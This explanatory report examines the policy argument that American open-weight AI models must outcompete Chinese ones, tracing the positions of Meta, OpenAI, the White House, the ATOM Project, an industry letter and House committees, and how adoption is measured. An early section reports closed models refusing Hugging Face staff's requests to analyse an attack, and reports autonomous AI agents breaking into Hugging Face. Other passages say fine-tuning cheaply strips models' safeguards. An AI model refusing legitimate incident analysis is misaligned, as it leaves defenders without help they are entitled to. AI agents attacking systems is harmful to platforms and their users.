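# The argument that American open-weight AI models must outcompete Chinese ones

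## What open-weight models are and what the argument claims

Since 2024, technology companies, members of Congress, federal officials and academic researchers have argued that American open-weight AI models must outcompete Chinese ones. They expect developers, companies and governments around the world to build on open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Most of the capable ones are now Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Some proponents cite national security, and others cite the health of American research or the sale of American chips. Critics dispute almost every step of the argument, including whether a model's country of origin matters and whether anyone should publish powerful models at all.

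### What a download allows

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The weights are the numbers inside that function, which training adjusts to improve its predictions. Together they determine how the finished model behaves, so a developer that publishes them gives away the working model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell, the customer sends text to the developer's product or paid interface and receives an answer, but never holds the weights.

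The most obvious reason to download a model is to run it privately. Many businesses and governments hold data that they cannot send to a closed vendor, and the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives this as one reason to encourage open models. A small enough model can also run without an internet connection. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Anyone may download Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, but few can run it because at one byte per weight it would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single graphics processor can hold.

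Running a model privately also frees the user from the developer's rules. In July 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share models. When its staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts.

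Researchers who have a model's weights can also measure what happens inside it between question and answer, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same system a year later. But the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source software requires. A fully open model is one whose developer publishes the training data, code and training record along with the weights. A public consortium in Switzerland has released weights, data and code for a national model, but most developers release only the weights.

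Finally, the holder can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it. This is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples that adapts the model to a task, a language or a style of answer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists specialised professional work and languages with little written material among the uses that closed developers might not prioritise. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

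In exchange, the developer gives up control. A company that runs a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, watch requests for signs of misuse and close accounts. After publishing weights, it can do none of this. It can release a better version, but it can't recall copies of the old one. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reported on a letter to the White House in which American start-up founders pointed out that copying weights across borders costs next to nothing. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often ship monitoring tools with their weights, but users can easily switch them off. The paper also counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

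### Building on someone else's model

A base model is one that others train further to make their own models, called derivatives. The argument is mostly about derivatives, which can be hard to recognise. Uren's (2026) *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, made its own coding model from Kimi K2.5, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anysphere keeps that derivative proprietary, so an open Chinese base can end up inside a closed American product. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten launched Japan's largest model with some government funding, and that outsiders learned from its configuration files that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, another Chinese model. It also reports that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, has a base from Alibaba's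 Qwen family.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the other model's answers, so a closed model can serve as the source. American and Chinese developers may therefore each depend on the other's models. In July 2026, Trump administration officials accused Moonshot of distilling American closed models to make Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

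A developer publishes a model's weights under a licence, which sets out what others may legally do with them. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard open-source software licences, allow almost any use, including sale. Meta wrote a more restrictive licence for its Llama models, so a company could need its lawyers to work out whether a product complied. The Manhattan Institute reports that among open-weight models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese ones and 29% of the American ones use Apache 2.0 or MIT.

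Most users do not need their own hardware to use an open model. Because the weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model to customers, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers who use a hosted model send their data to the host, while those who run the model on their own machines send it to no one. An American firm that uses a Chinese model through an American cloud company therefore passes no data to the Chinese developer, whereas a firm that buys access directly from a developer such as Moonshot does. For this reason, Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, has argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server and not on who made the model, as Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports. Her point answers the common worry about data flowing to China, but it does not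 address whatever the Chinese developer's training put into the weights, which is present on any server that runs the model.

### The five premises

The argument took shape as the lead in open models passed from American to Chinese developers. Meta released the first Llama models in 2023, and SemiAnalysis counts Llama 2, from that summer, as the first open model to approach the most capable systems of the time. In July 2024 Llama 3 still outperformed every open Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the manifesto of the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when the gap between open and closed models was at its narrowest, according to *How far behind are open models?*. The White House published its Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In early August the ATOM Project published its manifesto and OpenAI released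 gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July. Between those dates, as officials talked of sanctions on Chinese laboratories, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 had signed.

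The campaigners put the case in different ways and seldom in full. Taken together, it needs five premises:

1. Developers worldwide will build on some country's open models, because closed models do not meet their needs for cost, control and privacy.
2. Chinese models hold that position or are taking it.
3. It matters which country supplies the models, for security, political content, research and influence.
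4. American open releases can win the position back.
5. The gains from doing so outweigh the risks of publishing weights that nobody can recall.

The first premise requires only that many developers will find closed models unsuitable. There is good evidence that some do. Uren summarises a congressional report of November 2026 on three American companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which weighed performance, cost, speed and flexibility when they chose models. According to the report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the word or word fragment by which developers charge) as Chinese ones when customers buy access through a paid interface. Three companies are a small sample, though, and prices change quickly.

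How true the second premise is depends on what one counts. In the latest week covered by UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), Chinese laboratories' models handled 73% of tokens on OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests on to many models. That figure excludes models people run on their own machines. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is broader, tracking about 1,500 open models.

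The third premise contains four claims. The first is that Chinese weights may contain flaws or hidden instructions, and the second is that products built on them will repeat Beijing's political line. The third is the ATOM Project's concern that American scientists now do much of their most fashionable research on Qwen, a model they did not see being developed. The fourth and broadest is about influence. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, describe the fear that Beijing could shape technical standards and safety rules for decades if governments, hospitals and banks run software built on its models.

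Any one of the four would give the premise some force, but they support different remedies. If hidden flaws are the whole problem, better testing or a rule against Chinese models in sensitive systems might be enough. The claim about influence is also in tension with the first premise. Developers like open weights partly because they can change supplier at will, and the signatories of the letter Nvidia published praise open models for sparing customers from lock-in. If switching is that easy, a supplier has less influence over its users.

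The fourth premise is needed to justify competing with Chinese models. Someone could accept the first three and conclude instead that Washington should restrict those models, which the White House was reportedly considering in July 2026. Anyone who prefers competition must believe that an American open model would take use that would otherwise have gone to a Chinese one. High download counts alone would not show this, since a new American open model might draw its users from American closed ones. The kind of release that would work also depends on what is holding American open models back. The Manhattan Institute sees the problem as voluntary, one-off releases, which leave developers unable to plan around the next one. The ATOM Project puts more weight on resources, and asks for at least one American laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading-edge processors.

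The fifth premise is that the gains outweigh the risks. The July letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Much depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If a Chinese laboratory has already published an equally capable model, an American release may add little risk. Hedlin goes further and argues that safety is a reason to release American models, because the world will use open models anyway and would be better off with safer American ones.

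### Leading in capability and leading in what others build on

None of the five premises states that the United States must have the most capable model in the world, which is a separate and more familiar claim. The US federal government makes both claims in the Action Plan. It opens the first chapter by demanding that America have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", and later says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research.

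A country can lose its lead in open models while keeping its lead in closed ones. In mid-2024 American companies had the best closed models and, in Llama 3, the best open one. Two years later they still led in closed models, but Chinese models had overtaken American ones among those that developers download and adapt. The closed lead was also thin. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks model capability, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on another widely used index in September 2026, and open models held the next four.

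A country can lead in capability without leading in adoption, because the two depend on different things. A laboratory leads in capability by doing best on the hardest problems. A developer who needs to sort a million customer messages doesn't need that, and will choose a model by its price, its licence, the range of sizes and whether it runs on the available hardware. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing has understood this better than Washington, and attributes this to a deliberate preference for systems that are cheap, open and easy to export. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, similarly says that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI are "not going to be sufficient" for leadership.

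Capability still matters somewhat among open models, since few people would build on one that lagged by several years. Consumer products follow a different pattern. UA.News reports that American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026, while Chinese laboratories dominated OpenRouter.

The two aims may also conflict. Closed laboratories pay for their next model partly by selling access to the current one, and free weights of nearly equal quality limit what they can charge. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, complained after the launch of Kimi K3 that open-weight models "deter AI capex", the capital spending on which progress at the frontier depends. Thorbecke, in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, expects the revenue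 to move to chipmakers, cloud companies and makers of applications. That would be good for Nvidia, which sells chips whichever country's models run on them, but less so for a company that relies on selling access to its own models. OpenAI still signed the July letter, while Anthropic did not.

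## Who makes the argument and in what form

Meta, OpenAI, the White House, the researcher Nathan Lambert, a coalition of technology companies and two House committees have each made a case for American open models. They start from different premises and make different requests, and most of them would gain from what they request.

### Meta

Meta made the case first and has changed its position more than once. In July 2024, when Llama was the leading family of open models, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook proprietary versions of Unix. The letter discussed China mainly as a country that might steal American models. Some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not have them, and Zuckerberg replied that spies could easily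 steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He did not need the second premise, since Chinese laboratories had not yet overtaken Llama. He also explained that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.

A year later he was more guarded, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a shift that might come before a retreat from open releases. The retreat came in April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* describes the launch as a break with Llama, which had fallen behind the rest of the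 industry, and as part of Zuckerberg's push to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. This commercial explanation fits the timing at least as well as the safety one.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, quotes its central claim: "Our goal should be for American open source models to be the best globally." Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models, doubting that restrictions would work, and asked Washington to remove the hurdles that American developers face, including Chinese rivals' advantage in training data. He also argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

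This version depends mostly on the fourth premise, that American releases can win users back if the government doesn't hinder them. The request would suit Meta because looser rules on training data would help its closed models as much as its open ones. Nolan suggests other motives too: recent Meta models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, investors wanted reassurance, and a commitment to openness gives the company a political argument for government support. She also notes that Llama had given Meta influence over outside developers while Meta's rivals earned more of the revenue.

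On October 12th Meta unveiled two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Alexandr Wang, its head of AI, called "the most capable US open-weight model to date". That claim, even if true, covers only American models. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* reports that three Chinese open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8, scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents complete coding tasks. This is only one test, but Meta built the model for coding.

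### OpenAI

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI had not published an open-weight language model for more than five years. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the highest priority. Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer, framed the change in national terms, saying he wanted the best open model in the world to be American.

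OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after testing how dangerous others could make it by fine-tuning. It explained the release in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). Of the six versions of the argument, this one puts the most weight on influence. OpenAI wrote, "The country that produces the most widely adopted AI models shapes the global standards", and called models a form of soft power. It wanted other countries to build their own systems on American foundations, or "on US-led rails". It expected open models to matter most to "swing states", the governments that might choose either American or Chinese AI.

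OpenAI says the influence would come from a network effect. When many developers use the same model, each developer's improvements and connections to other software become useful to the rest, which makes the model more attractive to new developers. The company's example is Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers. Linux supports the claim that open tools spread and improve through shared work, but it is much weaker support for the claim about national power, because its spread has not given any one government a say over its users.

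OpenAI asked the government for little. Months earlier it had told the White House that the country needed both open and closed models and did not have to choose between them. Releasing open-weight models served its business more directly. OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping foreign governments build AI infrastructure, could now offer models that governments could run locally if their laws forbid sending data abroad. A government that starts with a free model may later pay for a closed one. OpenAI also presented the release as a response to the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published two weeks before, so it could expect some goodwill in Washington.

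OpenAI's position was still ambivalent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 prompted officials to discuss restrictions. Altman wrote that he wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had taken no part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Yet Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made his complaint about open models and investment in the same month. Because OpenAI's business depends on selling access to closed models, it has reason to want an American open model to exist but to remain less capable than its own.

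### The AI Action Plan

The White House plan of 23 July 2025 made the argument official policy. It states, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," and gives their "geostrategic value" as the reason. The plan does not define "American values", but a nearby passage calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

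The plan recommends five actions in support of open models:

- Improve the financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme of the National Science Foundation.
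- Prepare that programme to run permanently and to serve more researchers and teachers.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research and development.
- Bring companies and other interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these recommendations funds the training of a leading open model or requires a company to publish one. The decision to release is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's part is limited to creating a supportive environment. The last recommendation does not specify American models, so a small business that followed it in August 2025 and picked the strongest open model available would probably have picked a Chinese one.

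The drafters were therefore confident about the third premise and left the fourth to the market. They did not address the fifth, since the passage on open models contains nothing about the danger of publishing weights. Their support for open models is also in tension with the rest of the plan. The White House's official overview, *America's AI Action Plan*, calls for driving the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide while preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". An open-weight model serves the first goal well but makes the second impossible, because an adversary can download it like anyone else.

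The argument has an obvious appeal for the administration, because countries that adopt American models are more likely to adopt American chips and standards too. The recommendations also cost little and fit a chapter that is mainly about removing regulation.

### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert thought the plan had the right tone but too little to back it up. He was then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that builds fully open models, and wrote the newsletter Interconnects. In early August 2025 he launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, which he had first called the American DeepSeek Project.

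Lambert's diagnosis in Interconnects starts with how the United States came to lead in AI. Google invented the Transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, and published it so that researchers everywhere could build on it. American companies have since grown secretive, and many of the country's leading scientists have joined them. Chinese laboratories meanwhile adopted the older American practice of publishing models along with reports on how they made them. He does not blame the closed laboratories, whose work he calls extraordinary. He thinks they inevitably concentrate on the next model they have to train, while a wider community of researchers can pursue ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results. That community needs strong models it can open up and study.

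Lambert also thought Americans had misread Meta's troubles when they usually blamed Llama 4's disappointing release on a stumble by the company. He pointed out that China had at least five labs releasing strong open models, while the United States had, in effect, one company doing so regularly, so one of the Chinese labs was always likely to be ahead. By his count, the top ten open models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, were all Chinese at the time.

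The project's headline request is a single laboratory with 10,000 or more leading-edge chips, but the full text asks for several clusters of that size in several centres, so that one failure would not end the effort and the teams could learn from each other. Lambert insists on concentrating resources within each centre because a laboratory of this kind has to run many experiments while it carries out a large training run, and the same money spread over dozens of small projects would never produce a leading model. For the same reason, he warns against the famous figure of 5 million dollars for training DeepSeek V3, which leaves out most of what it takes to develop such a model. He wanted results within 6 to 12 months, and he thought the National AI Research Resource, on which the Action Plan relies, could not deliver them alone. He appealed to companies, philanthropists and government agencies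 for the money but did not propose how to divide the cost.

Lambert's version gives research a more central place than any other. The manifesto devotes a single paragraph to hidden flaws in Chinese models, censorship and the possibility that China is dumping AI below cost, as it has dumped other exports. Lambert hardly argues for the fifth premise and simply endorses the Action Plan's view that the benefits far outweigh the risks measured so far. He said he was not raising money or founding an organisation, but laboratories like the one that employed him would be obvious candidates for any resulting funding, which is a reason to check his estimate of what is needed against others.

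### The industry letter of July 2026

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July 2026, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft shepherded the letter and that its aim was clearly to head off a ban or limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote his first post on X about the letter.

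The signatories begin with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now underlies most of the internet. They argue that American leadership in AI will depend more on spreading it through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms than on having the single best model. Most organisations, they say, need a reasonably priced model that suits the job, and can keep the most expensive systems for the hardest problems. They ask the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask officials, who were then accusing Moonshot of theft by distillation, not to treat all distillation as theft.

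The companies that signed Nvidia's letter concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find faults that one company would miss. They add that closed models can also be breached, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, a single failure would affect everyone. The signatories offer no measurements for any of this. They did have a recent example in the attack on Hugging Face, whose staff had turned to a Chinese open model after closed ones refused to help.

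China appears nowhere in the text. The signatories make a strong case for the first premise and part of a case for the fifth, but they never claim that it matters whether a model is American or Chinese. Their businesses help to explain why. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. Cloud and hosting companies on the list earn money from Chinese models as readily as from American ones, and DoorDash, which signed after the launch, was using Chinese models in its own operations. Despite the letter's title, the list even includes foreign companies, among them Mistral of France and SAP and Siemens of Germany. Two days earlier, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, 179 start-ups had told the White House in a letter of their own that access to foreign open models was a matter of commercial survival.

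The omission made the letter easy for Beijing to like. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarised it at length and without objection in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) observed that Xi Jinping was also speaking up for openness and against restrictions, and that Huang, who had called Chinese open models "excellent", sounded closer to Beijing than to the more hawkish OpenAI and Anthropic.

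Early coverage divided the industry by commercial interest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at launch, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* identified them as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. The division became less clear when Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports. Meta had signed at launch, although it had kept Muse Spark closed since April.

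Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open weights, but he disputed the letter's claims about safety. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central points out that the first two would protect the money Anthropic spends on training. The signatories' requests would protect their own businesses in the same way.

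### The House committees

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began to investigate why American companies were using Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November the committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released their report, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

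The chairmen build their foreword on an analogy with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks. Phone companies, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay $5 billion to have it removed and replaced. The chairmen see the same pattern with DJI's drones, which police departments, farmers and power companies had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. In the House Homeland Security Committee's text they argue that AI will be worse, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

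The analogy with Huawei describes well how the dependence begins. Buyers chose Huawei for the price, and the companies the committees questioned gave price as a major reason for choosing Chinese models. The analogy is weaker on how hard the dependence is to end. The chairmen themselves write that replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing the telecoms equipment took years. A network operator also keeps needing the manufacturer's parts and updates, but a company that has downloaded a model can run it indefinitely without contacting the developer. The remaining problem is finding the model's derivatives, which is harder than finding a radio on a tower.

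The report has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. They choose them for cost, customisation and performance close to the best, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
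4. China distributes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent, with state policy and capital behind it, and has begun to collect the revenue.
5. The risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave and how secure they are.

The first two findings restate the first and second premises, and the committees had company documents to draw on. The fifth finding is the weakest. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because buyers should suspect any model, wherever it comes from, of carrying risks that tests may not detect. He still supports the report's main proposal, a national initiative to build American open models, because he thinks the larger danger is that cheaper Chinese models win.

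The chairmen warn that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu has powerful hacking abilities and that anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This complicates their own argument, because an equally capable American open model would have the same weakness.

The chairmen have no models to sell, but the Select Committee exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party, so its members gain attention and authority when the threat looks large. The committees also consulted frontier AI developers, and those companies would most like Congress to act on the finding about extraction.

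### Where the versions conflict

The six agree that America should have strong open models, but they disagree about what to do with Chinese ones. Garbarino and Moolenaar want to ban them from government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Zuckerberg opposes any restriction on foreign models, and the start-ups say they cannot manage without the Chinese ones. The Action Plan calls only for testing them, and Lambert asks only for a better alternative. The committees' proposed ban is much narrower than a general one, but its clause on contract work might still apply widely. For instance, a software company that uses Cursor to write code for a federal agency could be relying on a derivative of Kimi K2.5 without knowing it.

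Lambert is nearly alone in wanting American laboratories to publish their training data. He wants them to release it with the weights, code and intermediate versions of each model, because scientists otherwise cannot tell why a model behaves as it does. The Action Plan acknowledges that academic research often depends on training data but recommends nothing that would make developers release it. The July signatories want the government to invest in shared datasets and do not offer their own. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not its training data. Zuckerberg wants American companies to have easier access to data, which is different from publishing it. Disclosing data reveals part of a company's method to competitors and may invite lawsuits from the people who own the material, so the companies are unlikely to become less reluctant on their own.

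They also disagree about distillation. The letter's signatories defend it as an ordinary technique and want the law to deal only with unlawful copying, while the chairmen want to impose costs on Chinese developers who extract capabilities from American models. The chairmen also propose giving American open-model developers lawful access to the outputs of the best closed models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight this. Meta does not need such access because it made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own closed model, but a laboratory that publishes everything has no stronger closed model of its own to distill.

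That advantage affects how good American open models ought to be. Lambert wants them to be the best in the world. Meta and OpenAI earn, or hope to earn, more from the models they keep closed, and in October 2026 Meta put its newest work into Wonder and gave away Muse Spark. If Chinese laboratories keep publishing their strongest models, an American policy that relies on companies' second-best models may not win back many users.

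The advocates also promise users opposite things. OpenAI's text presents open models as a way to bring other countries onto American foundations and keep them there. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*, Huang wrote that open models "enable sovereignty" and that every country will build AI. A government that takes Huang at his word would use an American model while it is the best available and switch when a Chinese company releases a better one.

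## Whose open models developers use, and how that is measured

The first premise is that many developers will build on open models, and the second is that those models are mostly Chinese or soon will be. Nobody can check either claim directly, because a company that has downloaded a model can run it for years without outsiders knowing. Researchers therefore count downloads, published derivatives, the text that passes through routing services, and customer spending. Chinese models lead American ones on most of these measures, but the lead ranges from a few percentage points to more than two to one.

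### Downloads

Most developers of open models publish them on Hugging Face, which records a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, whether a person or an automated script made the request. A software team that tests its code 200 times a day, fetching a small model afresh each time, would generate 73,000 downloads in a year, even if nobody read the model's output. A retailer that downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers to summarise 250,000 support cases a day would generate one download, although the model would process about 91 million cases in a year.

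Download counts overstate the use of small models, which engineers tend to choose for automated tests, and understate the use of models that companies keep on their own machines. They also leave out copies that cloud companies store and reuse, and downloads from other sites such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

Lambert and Brand tried to produce cleaner numbers for the ATOM Report. They track language models released since ChatGPT and leave out image generators and models that only classify or index text, because such small tools can dominate the totals but matter little to the technology's progress. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for six large developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, their own program has recorded every public model's running total each day.

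By this count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times.

The exact date when the Chinese total moved ahead is somewhat uncertain because Lambert and Brand switched methods in about the same month. They removed abnormal spikes from the older figures but not from the newer ones. They also give the total for all tracked models as 2.04 billion in one place and over 3 billion in another, perhaps because only the smaller figure leaves out the spikes. A consistent method might move the crossover by some weeks, but it probably would not remove the gap, which grew from 23 million downloads at the end of July 2025 to 428 million by March 2026.

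Most of the Chinese lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. The other Chinese developers together have about 210 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama. Much of Qwen's total comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as everything published by Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Automated tests inflate the counts of small models like these, though many businesses also have good reasons to run them.

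Hugging Face (2026) counts all kinds of models, not only language models, and finds a much narrower Chinese lead. Chinese models took 41% of downloads over the past year. The American share often quoted beside it, 36.5%, comes from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which summarizes the same data for February 2025 to February 2026. Lambert and Brand's totals for almost the same twelve months work out to 62% Chinese and 32% American.

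Both sets of figures come from Hugging Face's records, so they must differ mainly because the compilers include different models or assign them to countries differently. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to date to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, and the national shares depend on whether a compiler leaves these out or puts them in a separate category. Neither count includes the downloaders' locations. Hugging Face finds that developers mostly use models from their own region, so part of the Chinese lead may come from Chinese developers using Chinese models, which would not be evidence that the rest of the world is moving to them.

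Lambert and Brand also propose a measure that corrects for size and age, which they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has received t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among models in the same size class b. A score of 1 means the model has as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of its size had at that age, and a score of 10 means it has ten times as many.

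American models look much stronger on this measure. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion weights, scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 stayed below 1, though Zhipu's next model, GLM-5, reached 20 after a month.

Raw download totals by size class also give a more even picture. On 23 May 2026 American models led four of the seven classes, and Chinese models led the two smallest and the largest. But some of the American leads are fragile. Two of the four leaders were Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and gpt-oss, with 37.8 million downloads, had few rivals in its class, where the runner-up had 6.1 million. The figures still rule out the strongest version of the second premise, that developers everywhere have stopped choosing American open models.

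### Derivatives

The number of derivatives is closer to what the argument is about, since anyone who publishes a derivative has built on the base model. Model pages on Hugging Face have a tag naming the base model. Lambert and Brand count the tagged models with more than five downloads, leaving out copies that users have only repackaged to run on a laptop.

Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024, when many people were adapting the French company Mistral's models, to 4%. Qwen had 69% in February 2026, leaving about one point for all other Chinese developers combined. DeepSeek and Moonshot are known for models with hundreds of billions of weights or more, which few people have the hardware to retrain.

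Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, and says that Alibaba's models have more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. Including every model that tags Qwen raises the figure above 200,000. Most of these models are experiments. According to baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), 1.5% of the models on the platform accounted for 99.2% of all downloads by August 2026, so the great majority of published models have almost no users. Spam can also distort the count, and Lambert and Brand blame it for most of an apparent surge in Qwen derivatives in June 2024.

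The more serious omission is private work. A company that retrains Qwen on its customer records and does not publish the result adds nothing to the total, although it may depend on the model far more than a hobbyist who uploads ten variations, all of which are counted.

### Tokens and revenue

OpenRouter can record how much text each model processes. The retailer in the example above would count in proportion to its 250,000 cases a day, but only if it sent them through OpenRouter and not to its own servers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from the service for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter. By then more than five million developers were using OpenRouter.

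OpenRouter's data is a large but unusual sample. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that its customers also lean towards open models, because the point of the service is to be able to switch between models.

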